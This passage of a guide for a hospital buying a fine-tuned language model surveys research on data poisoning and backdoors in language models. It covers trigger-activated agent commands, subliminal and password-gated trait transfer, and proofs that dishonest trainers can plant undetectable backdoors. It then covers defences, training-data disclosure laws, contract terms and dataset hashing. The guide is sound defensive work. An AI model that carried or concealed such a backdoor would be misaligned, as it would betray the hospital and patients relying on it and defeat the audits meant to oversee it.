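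These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 32 attempts. The largest agent's 92.7% could therefore result from a chance of only about 8% on each attempt. But an agent that reads thousands of files a day gives an attacker many attempts. On ordinary prompts the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and before the agent training the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean one.

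The amount of poison was also much larger than in the 250-document study. The 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000. With only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded occasionally.

Model size had the opposite effect in the experiment on web comments. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then on clean instructions. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Perhaps clean data can correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains. Either way, the hospital can't rely on its own fine-tuning to clean a base model.

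### Traits passed on through model-written data

Filtering out suspicious text does not always help, because harmful training data can look unrelated to the behaviour it causes. This matters if a provider uses another model to write extra examples for the hospital.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes acquired the same obsession. Researchers call this subliminal learning and have observed it in open-weight models and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

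The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA adapters. If that is right, updating all the weights might avoid it, but a customer may not know which method its provider uses. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

A later attack adapts the idea to more realistic data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that their attack worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model they trained on it. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They could also make the behaviour appear only after the model received a password. A hospital employee could read every added note and find nothing wrong, so the hospital should ask which model wrote the notes and who controlled its instructions. Draganov and colleagues recommend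 examining the trained model as well as the data.

### Laboratory attacks and commercial services

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, some of them through commercial services. Souly and colleagues, for example, repeated part of their fine-tuning study on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API and got similar results. This shows that a commercial service could train a backdoor into a model when the customer's file contained poisoned examples. These experiments don't measure how often providers or their suppliers plant backdoors in customers' models.

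Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks on web datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but their copies of that dataset ended in August 2022. The search covered only one method of attack and did not cover training services.

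Customers' complaints would be a poor guide to how often providers depart from the agreed training, because a customer whose provider stopped at step 900 would receive a working model and might never suspect anything. So the hospital should choose which checks to buy based mainly on how much harm a deviation could do and how much it would cost to detect.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

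Testing more notes seems a natural response to the risk of a backdoor. If triggers occur in a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If one in a billion ordinary notes contains the trigger and the hospital tests 10,000 of them, the chance that the test includes the trigger is about 0.001%. An attacker can reduce that chance further by choosing a trigger that ordinary notes never contain. A high score on random tests therefore can't rule out a backdoor, and the hospital would have to search for the trigger deliberately.

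*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no feasible search would find a backdoor hidden in a model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model performs well in the bank's tests. The company then sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves them.

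"Undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the size of the problem. The researchers proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

If the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The altered model checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography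 relies on the same assumption.

A tester who can also read the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide. The researchers proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. Even a tester with the complete model and all the training data may be unable to tell whether such a network has a backdoor. One version of this result assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers make similar assumptions when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers.

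In this stronger result, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. An auditor who checked the dataset and every later calculation would find nothing wrong.

This doesn't prove that every backdoor is undetectable. The networks in the stronger result keep their random first layer, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the many layers of the hospital's language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe that result as a proof of concept. Scanners that look for backdoors in a model's weights may still catch cruder ones, but a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor in general.

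Further training may not help either. The paper also proves that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero, which means ordinary training steps leave its weights unchanged. A customer that fine-tuned such a network would presumably notice that the network had learned nothing.

### Defences that the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a customer who receives a finished model from a trainer it does not trust. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer could instead make the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure. Their strongest backdoor requires the trainer to cheat only in choosing random numbers, so the proof would have to cover that choice too. The customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long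 as at least one server is honest.

Such proofs require much more computation than the training alone, and they suit only customers who know exactly what training they want. A hospital that supplies its own script and rents machines could in principle demand a proof that the provider ran the script. If the hospital instead hires the provider for its expertise, the provider chooses the procedure, and a proof that it followed that procedure is worth much less. The researchers left that case for future work.

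An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on poisoned examples, which indicate when it should misbehave. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This argument does not apply to the 2022 backdoors, because there the trainer controls the random numbers or the weights.

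The hospital would still have to obtain examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide a way to do that. It also doesn't show that the hospital could detect a backdoor. In practice, it is probably useful after an incident, when investigators have some examples of the bad behaviour and want to block the rest.

A different approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u* and for *y* − *u*, then has it add the two results:

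(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*.

With *x* = 7, *y* = 5 and *u* = 40, the program would add 47 and −35 to get 12. The random number *u* changes the numbers being added, so a fault that affects only 7 + 5 does no damage. The three calls may still hit other faults, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

The researchers proved that similar methods can remove backdoors, even undetectable ones, from some machine-learning models without access to the weights. The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a known kind of mathematical rule, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a shallow decision tree. A hospital could perhaps use this for a simple risk score. No comparable formula describes a good summary of a clinical note, so the method does not yet protect the model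 the hospital ordered.

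## Reading training-data disclosures and negotiating access

The hospital knows what is in its own 128,000 notes but much less about the trillions of tokens used to train the base model, and it cannot reliably find out by testing the finished model. The EU and California now require many developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Japan asks them to do so voluntarily. A customer that wants more detail has to negotiate for it.

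### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most base models a customer might want to fine-tune, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. Providers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before placing a model on the EU market.

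The template is a six-page form with three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the training data's types (such as text or images), overall size and other characteristics, such as languages. A version field links to earlier editions of the summary.

The second section lists the sources of the data under six headings:

- public datasets
- non-public datasets, such as licensed archives
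- material that the provider crawled or scraped from the web
- data from users of the provider's own products
- synthetic data, with the models that generated it
- anything else

In the third section, the provider explains how it respected rights holders' limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so providers don't have to list every item. For scraped material, they name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, and smaller firms can name fewer. A website that supplied a few poisoned pages would therefore probably not appear.

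The duty to publish a training-data summary has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a hospital that chooses a 2024 model may find that the provider has not published a summary and has not broken the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove the duty.

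Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The AI Office asked them to provide the missing summaries and explain how they follow copyright rules. According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies on 11 October. The requests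 do not establish that anyone broke the law.

### What a customer can receive privately

The Act also gives some customers a right to unpublished information. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that providers must document certain information and give it to authorities or "downstream providers", which are organizations that build AI systems on someone else's model. The hospital may qualify if it puts such a system into service under its own name, but probably not if it only subscribes to a finished product.

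Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII set out what the downstream provider should receive. The list includes the model's structure and number of weights, its licence, its acceptable uses, its input and output formats, and what a customer needs to integrate it. It also includes information about the training data, "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". The public summary barely covers curation, which means selecting and filtering the data.

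This right has two limits. Providers may protect trade secrets, so the hospital might receive a paragraph about filtering instead of the actual rules. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A hospital that downloads an exempt model may have only the public summary.

The hospital should still ask for the Annex XII documents before it signs, and cite the article in its request. A provider that has already prepared them can send them with little effort.

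### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the law's 12 topics, which include:

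- the sources or owners of the datasets
- their size, which can be an estimate
- whether they contain copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected and first used the data
- how and why it cleaned them
- whether it used synthetic data

A developer must publish again when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes a system. This would rarely affect the hospital, because the law applies to systems for the public and doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as the public. The law could cover a chatbot for patients.

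AB 2013 contains no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. It also leaves developers a lot of room to be vague. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and lists broad groups of data: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A hospital choosing between two OpenAI models could not tell from this disclosure how their training data differed.

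Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that forcing it to disclose trade secrets would take its property without compensation.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures, which made it harder to argue that a disclosure must reveal valuable secrets.

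The judge also treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. California takes the same position on appeal, and MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes its argument that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page describes a brief in which the institute supports the law and argues that it does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI.

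The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

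Developers must keep publishing while the appeal is pending. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a decision in xAI's favour would leave the constitutional questions open.

### Japan's voluntary code

Japan published a non-binding code on 25 August 2026. According to *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026), providers who accept the code should publish an overview of their models' structure, training methods, categories of training data and data collection methods. If they don't follow one of the code's principles, they should explain why. The code covers foreign companies that offer generative AI in Japan.

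Unlike the EU summary, the code lets outsiders ask about particular items. A rights holder preparing legal action can name a web address and ask whether the provider trained on material from it. A user whose output closely resembles an existing work can ask a similar question. The provider may still be unable to answer, because datasets change and other companies often collected the data.

Brinsa points out that companies with clean records have the most reason to join, while those at legal risk have reason to stay out. Japan's government plans to publish a list of the providers that notify it of their position. A provider's presence on that list would be only weak evidence of good data practices, but the hospital might find useful questions to ask in the provider's stated reasons for rejecting a principle.

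### How good the published summaries are

Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla searched for completed EU summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a Microsoft document that resembled one. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), splits the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. One assessor marked each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second checked the marks. The scoring gave important questions more weight and did not penalise providers for skipping questions that did not apply.

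The results fall under two headings, transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it).

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
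| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Apertus team completed every field of the template, marking those that did not apply. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 omitted whole sections, including the one on user data. For data sources, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Apertus scored 100% for transparency on public datasets, and Phi-4 scored 3.7%.

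The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, which did not label its document as an EU summary. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the law does not require a summary until August 2027.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because the paper describes each overall score as the average of the section scores, but some of the published scores don't match those averages. SmolLM's five section scores for usefulness average about 70%, not the published 86%, and Bielik's six average about 83%, not the published 71%. Using those averages would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is far too large for these discrepancies to matter.

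A high grade shows only that a provider completed the form well, because the assessors read the documents and did not inspect the training data. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires few details about such data.

The assessors found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that leading developers had still published none. They argued that if small open-source teams could produce summaries, wealthy companies could too. This is persuasive about the labor involved, but a large company with secret data and pending lawsuits has more to lose from publishing.

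It is less clear how far the leading developers have caught up since enforcement began. The Commission has not named the companies that received its August requests, and it sent requests only to companies outside the informal talks. A developer that was talking to the AI Office could therefore have lacked a summary without receiving a request. The hospital should look for the summary of the exact model it wants, beside the download or on the provider's legal pages, and ask the provider for a link if it finds nothing.

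### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A customer that finds no summary can get a rough idea of a developer's openness from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, including the five largest sources of each kind and whether any outside party has direct access to it.

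The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall is partly due to a harder test, because the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the top three companies.

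Companies that publish their model weights are not always open about their data either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs. This may be because business customers ask harder questions, but four companies are too few to be sure.

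The index is now a year old, and some of its scores are based on models that have since been replaced, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A hospital can use it to choose questions to ask a provider, but not to judge a current model's training data. In the index, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so the hospital should give more weight to a test on its own unpublished notes than to a published score.

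### Reasons for secrecy and what summaries leave out

Developers have a commercial reason to keep some details private. Choosing good data takes money and experiments, and a competitor that learned which sources worked could skip much of that effort. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. That argument is plausible for an exact recipe, but much less so for a statement that a developer used public web pages and licensed books.

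Legal risk is another reason developers publish vague summaries of their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion. A developer that publishes a detailed list may give future claimants evidence, but that risk is not a reason for customers to accept a vague summary.

Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some details of training data from the public. A full list of crawled domains could help an attacker find one whose registration has lapsed, and the exact filtering rules could help an attacker write text that passes them. But the same details would help a customer find poisoned material, so a provider can reasonably keep them off the public web and show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

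*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) raises a different objection to the summaries, arguing that a list of sources reveals little about how or why a developer chose, filtered and labelled the data. The public doesn't know, for instance, what determines which pages the large developers' crawlers collect first. Earlier research on crawlers found that this ordering can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

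Orr's point applies to the hospital. If the provider's software dropped the longest 2% of notes, the provider could still truthfully state in a summary that it had trained on the hospital's clinical notes. The hospital would learn about the omission only from the filtering rules or from counts of the notes before and after filtering. Orr goes too far, though, if he means that better lists would achieve little, because a customer can't question how a dataset was filtered without knowing that the provider used it.

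### Reading a summary line by line

SpeakLeash's summary for Bielik is good to practise on because Bielik, like the hospital's model, is a fine-tuned version of someone else's model. The table follows the template and uses what Blankvoort and colleagues report about SpeakLeash's answers.

| Part of the template | SpeakLeash's disclosure | What the hospital could check | What it would take on trust |
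|---|---|---|---|
| Model identification | Bielik is a fine-tuned version of Mistral | Whether its structure and weights resemble those Mistral published | What Mistral trained on |
| Size and characteristics | Polish and EU legal and administrative text; Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian | How well the model handles those languages and subjects | That training used these texts, and how much of each |
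| Public datasets | References to separate papers | The papers, and any datasets they name that are still available | That SpeakLeash used the same versions in full |
| Scraped data | Details that scored 51% for usefulness | Any domains it names, as they are today | What the pages contained on the day of the crawl |
| User data | Apparently none | Almost nothing | The whole claim |
| Synthetic data | Details that scored 100% | Public information about any model it names | The instructions that model received |
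| Processing | Details that scored 99% for transparency and 71% for usefulness | Samples of the public datasets, for material that filters should have caught | What the filters removed, and why |

The user-data entry is an inference from the assessors' scores. They gave that section full marks for transparency but found no follow-up answers to score for usefulness, as we would expect if SpeakLeash had reported using no user data.

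The first row matters most because the assessors found no summary from Mistral, so even a perfect summary from SpeakLeash would leave out the data used to train the original model. A hospital that reads only the summary for the model it is buying can easily miss this gap. The hospital should follow each "fine-tuned from" reference back to a model trained from scratch and look for a summary at every stage.

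Claims about what a provider did not use are the hardest to check. The hospital can inspect the datasets on the list, but that won't show whether the list is complete. If Bielik's trainers had added a private archive, every item in the table could still look right. Statistical tests on the finished model sometimes provide evidence of undeclared data, but a negative result doesn't prove there was none.

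The hospital should save a dated copy of the summary and its hash, since the provider may revise the page. It can then turn the last column into written questions. "Which version of this dataset did you use, and what is its hash?" is much better than "Is your data reliable?", because a false answer to the first question is easier to disprove.

A provider may also list a dataset's licence incorrectly without knowing it, so the hospital should check licences at the original source.

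### Contract terms and how they can fail

The contract can cover what the summaries leave out, especially the provider's own work on the hospital's notes. The wording below is a starting point for the hospital's lawyers.

A data warranty is the provider's promise about what it used to train the model. It should identify files by hash wherever possible: "The provider started from the base weights with hash A, used each of the 128,000 notes under Merkle root B exactly once, and used no other data." The hospital could then treat an extra dataset or an early stop as a breach without arguing about what "appropriate data" means.

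But the warranty is useful only if the hospital can discover a breach. Providers also often add "to the best of our knowledge", which may excuse a provider that never checked. The hospital can accept those words for the base model's original training data, which a fine-tuning firm may have no way to know, but it should refuse them for the fine-tuning. If the provider did not train the base model, it should pass on any promises the model's developer made to it.

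The next term covers changes after delivery: "The provider will give 30 days' notice before changing the weights, base model, hidden instructions, filters or number format of the hosted model, and will keep the old version available for testing during that time." The term includes number format because hosts sometimes store weights less precisely to save money, which can alter answers. A vaguer promise to report "material changes" lets the provider decide which changes to report.

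This term can fail when the provider has to fix a security problem immediately, so the contract should allow urgent changes with same-day notice. It can also fail if the provider rents the model from another company and doesn't hear about a change. The hospital should keep a fixed set of test prompts and run them regularly rather than wait for notice.

The contract should require the provider to keep the training code, settings, random numbers, order of notes and all 20 checkpoints, plus anything else needed to resume training from each one. Keeping these records is cheap. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 320 gigabytes of weights costs about $77 a year.

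However, a provider that writes its own logs can write false ones, and it may go out of business before anyone needs them. It should send the hospital a signed hash of each checkpoint as training proceeds and a full copy of the records at the end. The hospital could then detect later alterations, but not entries that were false from the start. The logs should identify notes by number and leave out their text, so that the hospital doesn't have another store of patient data to protect and eventually delete.

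An audit clause gives a third party the right to inspect the training, for example: "An auditor chosen by the hospital may inspect the training records, data and weights, and may repeat any part of the run, under a confidentiality agreement." The provider should have to respond to an audit request within a fixed period, perhaps ten working days. It can reasonably refuse an auditor that is a direct competitor, but it shouldn't choose the auditor.

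Many audit clauses cover less than they seem to. A provider may offer a certificate of its office security, which is no evidence of what data it used for training. It may also lack the right to show anyone the base model's data, in which case the auditor can examine only the fine-tuning. The contract should also specify who pays for the audit. One sensible arrangement is for the hospital to pay unless the auditor finds a serious breach.

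An indemnity makes the provider pay if other people bring claims over its conduct. The hospital's indemnity should cover claims about data the provider supplied or added, and the cost of telling patients if the provider leaks their notes. The provider will probably want a matching promise about the notes the hospital supplied, which is fair because only the hospital can ensure that it had the right to share them and removed patients' names properly.

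The usual weakness is a cap on liability. Suppose the hospital pays $20,000 for the project, the contract limits the provider's liability to the fees, and patients win $2 million. The provider would owe $20,000 and the hospital would have to pay the other $1.98 million. The hospital should ask for a higher cap on privacy and copyright claims and for proof of insurance, since a small provider may be unable to pay even under a higher cap. It should also check whether the contract excludes models that the customer has "modified". Fine-tuning is a modification, so such an exclusion could cancel the protection entirely.

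A hospital buying a few dollars' worth of training through a standard API probably won't be able to change any of these terms. It has more bargaining power with a smaller fine-tuning firm, or if several hospitals buy together. If it can win only one concession, it should ask for the complete training records and final weights. With those it can pay for an independent check later, whereas an indemnity from a provider that kept no records may be very hard to enforce.

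## Recording and inspecting the dataset before training

A contract can only refer to "128,000 notes under Merkle root B" if someone has computed root B from a fixed set of files. The hospital has to do this before training starts. If it waits, it can't show that the files it holds are the ones it sent. The usual order of work is:

1. List every source and its licence.
2. Freeze a copy of the data.
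3. Hash each record.
4. Publish the Merkle root.
5. Log every filter and transformation.
6. Inspect a sample.
7. Hand the dataset over.

Any later change to the data means hashing it again, because each version needs its own root.

### Sources and licences

The source list for the hospital's own notes is short. It includes the departments, the record system, the export date and the legal basis for using the notes. If the provider suggests adding public datasets, such as collections of medical questions and answers, the hospital also needs to know the licence of each one and add it to the list.

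The licence labels on popular download sites are unreliable. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered every licence that the main sites listed for a dataset, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest counted.

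| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets listed too permissively |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The annotators found a licence for about 69% of the datasets, and in most of those cases the site hadn't shown it. Wrong labels often arose because contributors had copied the code's licence instead of the dataset's.

The last column combines datasets that the site labelled wrongly with datasets for which it listed no licence but the annotators found a restrictive one. A wrong label is more dangerous, because a customer who sees a blank field at least knows to look further. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed about 176 of these and found no licence for 164. For the other 122, about a quarter, they found terms that allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Some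 of those 122 cases are debatable, because the annotators treated OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence, and it is disputed whether that ban binds third parties.

The audit covered popular collections as they stood in 2023, so the rates may not hold for other datasets or for today's labels. Its annotators recorded what dataset creators claimed without checking whether the creators owned the material, so someone who compiled newspaper articles could have attached a generous licence that they had no right to give. A later audit by the same group (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) went beyond text datasets.

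The hospital can follow the annotators' method. It should find the licence in the creators' own paper or repository and save a dated copy. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat a dataset with no licence as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. A hospital should probably be more cautious, since copyright usually applies even without a notice. If it finds no licence, it can ask the creator for permission or leave the dataset out.

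### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Freezing a copy means saving the actual files somewhere nobody can overwrite them. This is easy for the notes but harder for sources like the 5,000 public medical articles in the earlier example, which the contract identified only by web address.

Curators publish lists of web addresses instead of the files because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images listed in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. But the files can change even before anyone uses the dataset, as website owners redesign pages, compress images or let domains lapse. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and Carlini and colleagues found that on the day of its release in 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

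If the curator stores a hash of each item's content beside its address, anyone who downloads the item can discard it if it no longer matches. One edition of LAION-5B came with hashes of the addresses and captions instead, so a swapped image would have passed the check. Hashes also help only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets included image hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset compared them. The curators of six large datasets have since added image hashes at the researchers' suggestion, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

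This defence can discard much of a dataset because it also rejects files with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have left only a third of the dataset. If the hospital's 5,000 articles changed and disappeared at the same rates, about 1,670 would match, 2,730 would have changed and 600 would be gone. Whole web pages could match even less often than images, because a rotating advertisement changes the hash on every visit. Hashing only the extracted text of each article avoids that problem if the hospital also records which extraction software it used.

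A mismatch is also weak evidence of an attack. Carlini and colleagues estimated that about 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within five months of its release, but they found no sign of an attack on that dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image is resized, would let the customer keep many of the images that changed harmlessly. But an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so relying on perceptual hashes gives up most of the protection.

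For a few thousand articles, it is simpler for the hospital to download them once, if the licences allow it, keep the files and have the provider train only on those. Later changes to the websites then won't affect the training data.

Hashes can't help if a page was already bad when the curator saved it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia if the site didn't block them. They suggest waiting before finalizing the snapshot so that it can include trusted editors' corrections. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The hospital could similarly download its articles twice, a week apart, and have someone read the ones that changed.

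### The manifest and the Merkle root

Once the copy is frozen, the hospital can write a manifest, a list with one entry for each record. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 |
| Source | Cardiology discharge letters, December export |
| Legal basis or licence | Hospital's own records, research approval on file |
| Size | 4,118 bytes |
| Secret random number | Held by the hospital |
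| Hash of the note and random number | 7c1e…a90b |

Two notes that look identical on screen can have different hashes if they come from systems that mark the end of a line differently. The hospital should choose one text format and convert everything to it before hashing.

The next step is to build the Merkle tree, in which the 128,000 hashes give 64,000, then 32,000, and so on down to one. This takes 17 rounds, because 17 is the smallest whole number for which

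2^17 = 131,072 ≥ 128,000.

To show that record 48,213 belongs to the dataset, the hospital supplies the note, its random number and one neighbouring hash for each level. With SHA-256, a standard formula whose hashes are 32 bytes long, the neighbouring hashes take up

17 × 32 = 544 bytes.

The whole dataset is around half a gigabyte of text, so the proof is about a millionth of its size. The complete list of record hashes is about 4 megabytes.

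If the provider's copy has a different root, the two parties can also use the tree to find what changed. They compare the two hashes just below the root, follow whichever one differs, and repeat. If only one note has changed, they find it after 17 levels without sending the dataset again.

These short proofs work only for records in the dataset. To show that a particular patient's note is absent, the hospital has to search the full manifest. It should therefore keep the manifest and the random numbers as carefully as the notes.

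Publishing the root can be as simple as printing it in the contract that both parties sign. Curators of public datasets could send different lists to different people, so Carlini and colleagues suggest using public logs like those for website certificates.

### A log of every change

Filters can do as much damage as an attacker, and a root computed over the original notes won't show what a filter later removed. The hospital therefore needs a log that links each version of the dataset to the previous one. In the invented log below, the hospital exported slightly more notes than it needed.

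| Change | Made by | Notes before | Notes after | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export from the record system | Hospital | n/a | 131,000 | R1 |
| Remove exact duplicates | Hospital | 131,000 | 128,600 | R2 |
| Remove notes that still contain names | Hospital | 128,600 | 128,000 | B |
| Remove notes above a length limit | Provider | 128,000 | 125,440 | R4 |

The last row is the earlier example of software that dropped the longest 2% of notes. The counts make the fault obvious.

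A draft standard from the web standards body W3C (2012) offers a general vocabulary for such logs. It separates entities (such as a version of the dataset), activities (such as running a filter) and the agents responsible for them. The hospital doesn't need the formal notation, but every row of its log should identify all three. Each row should also include a hash of the script and its settings, so that an auditor can run the script on the frozen copy and check whether it produces the same root. This check usually fails if a language model or a person did the editing, because a second attempt may give different text. The hospital then has to keep the edited files themselves.

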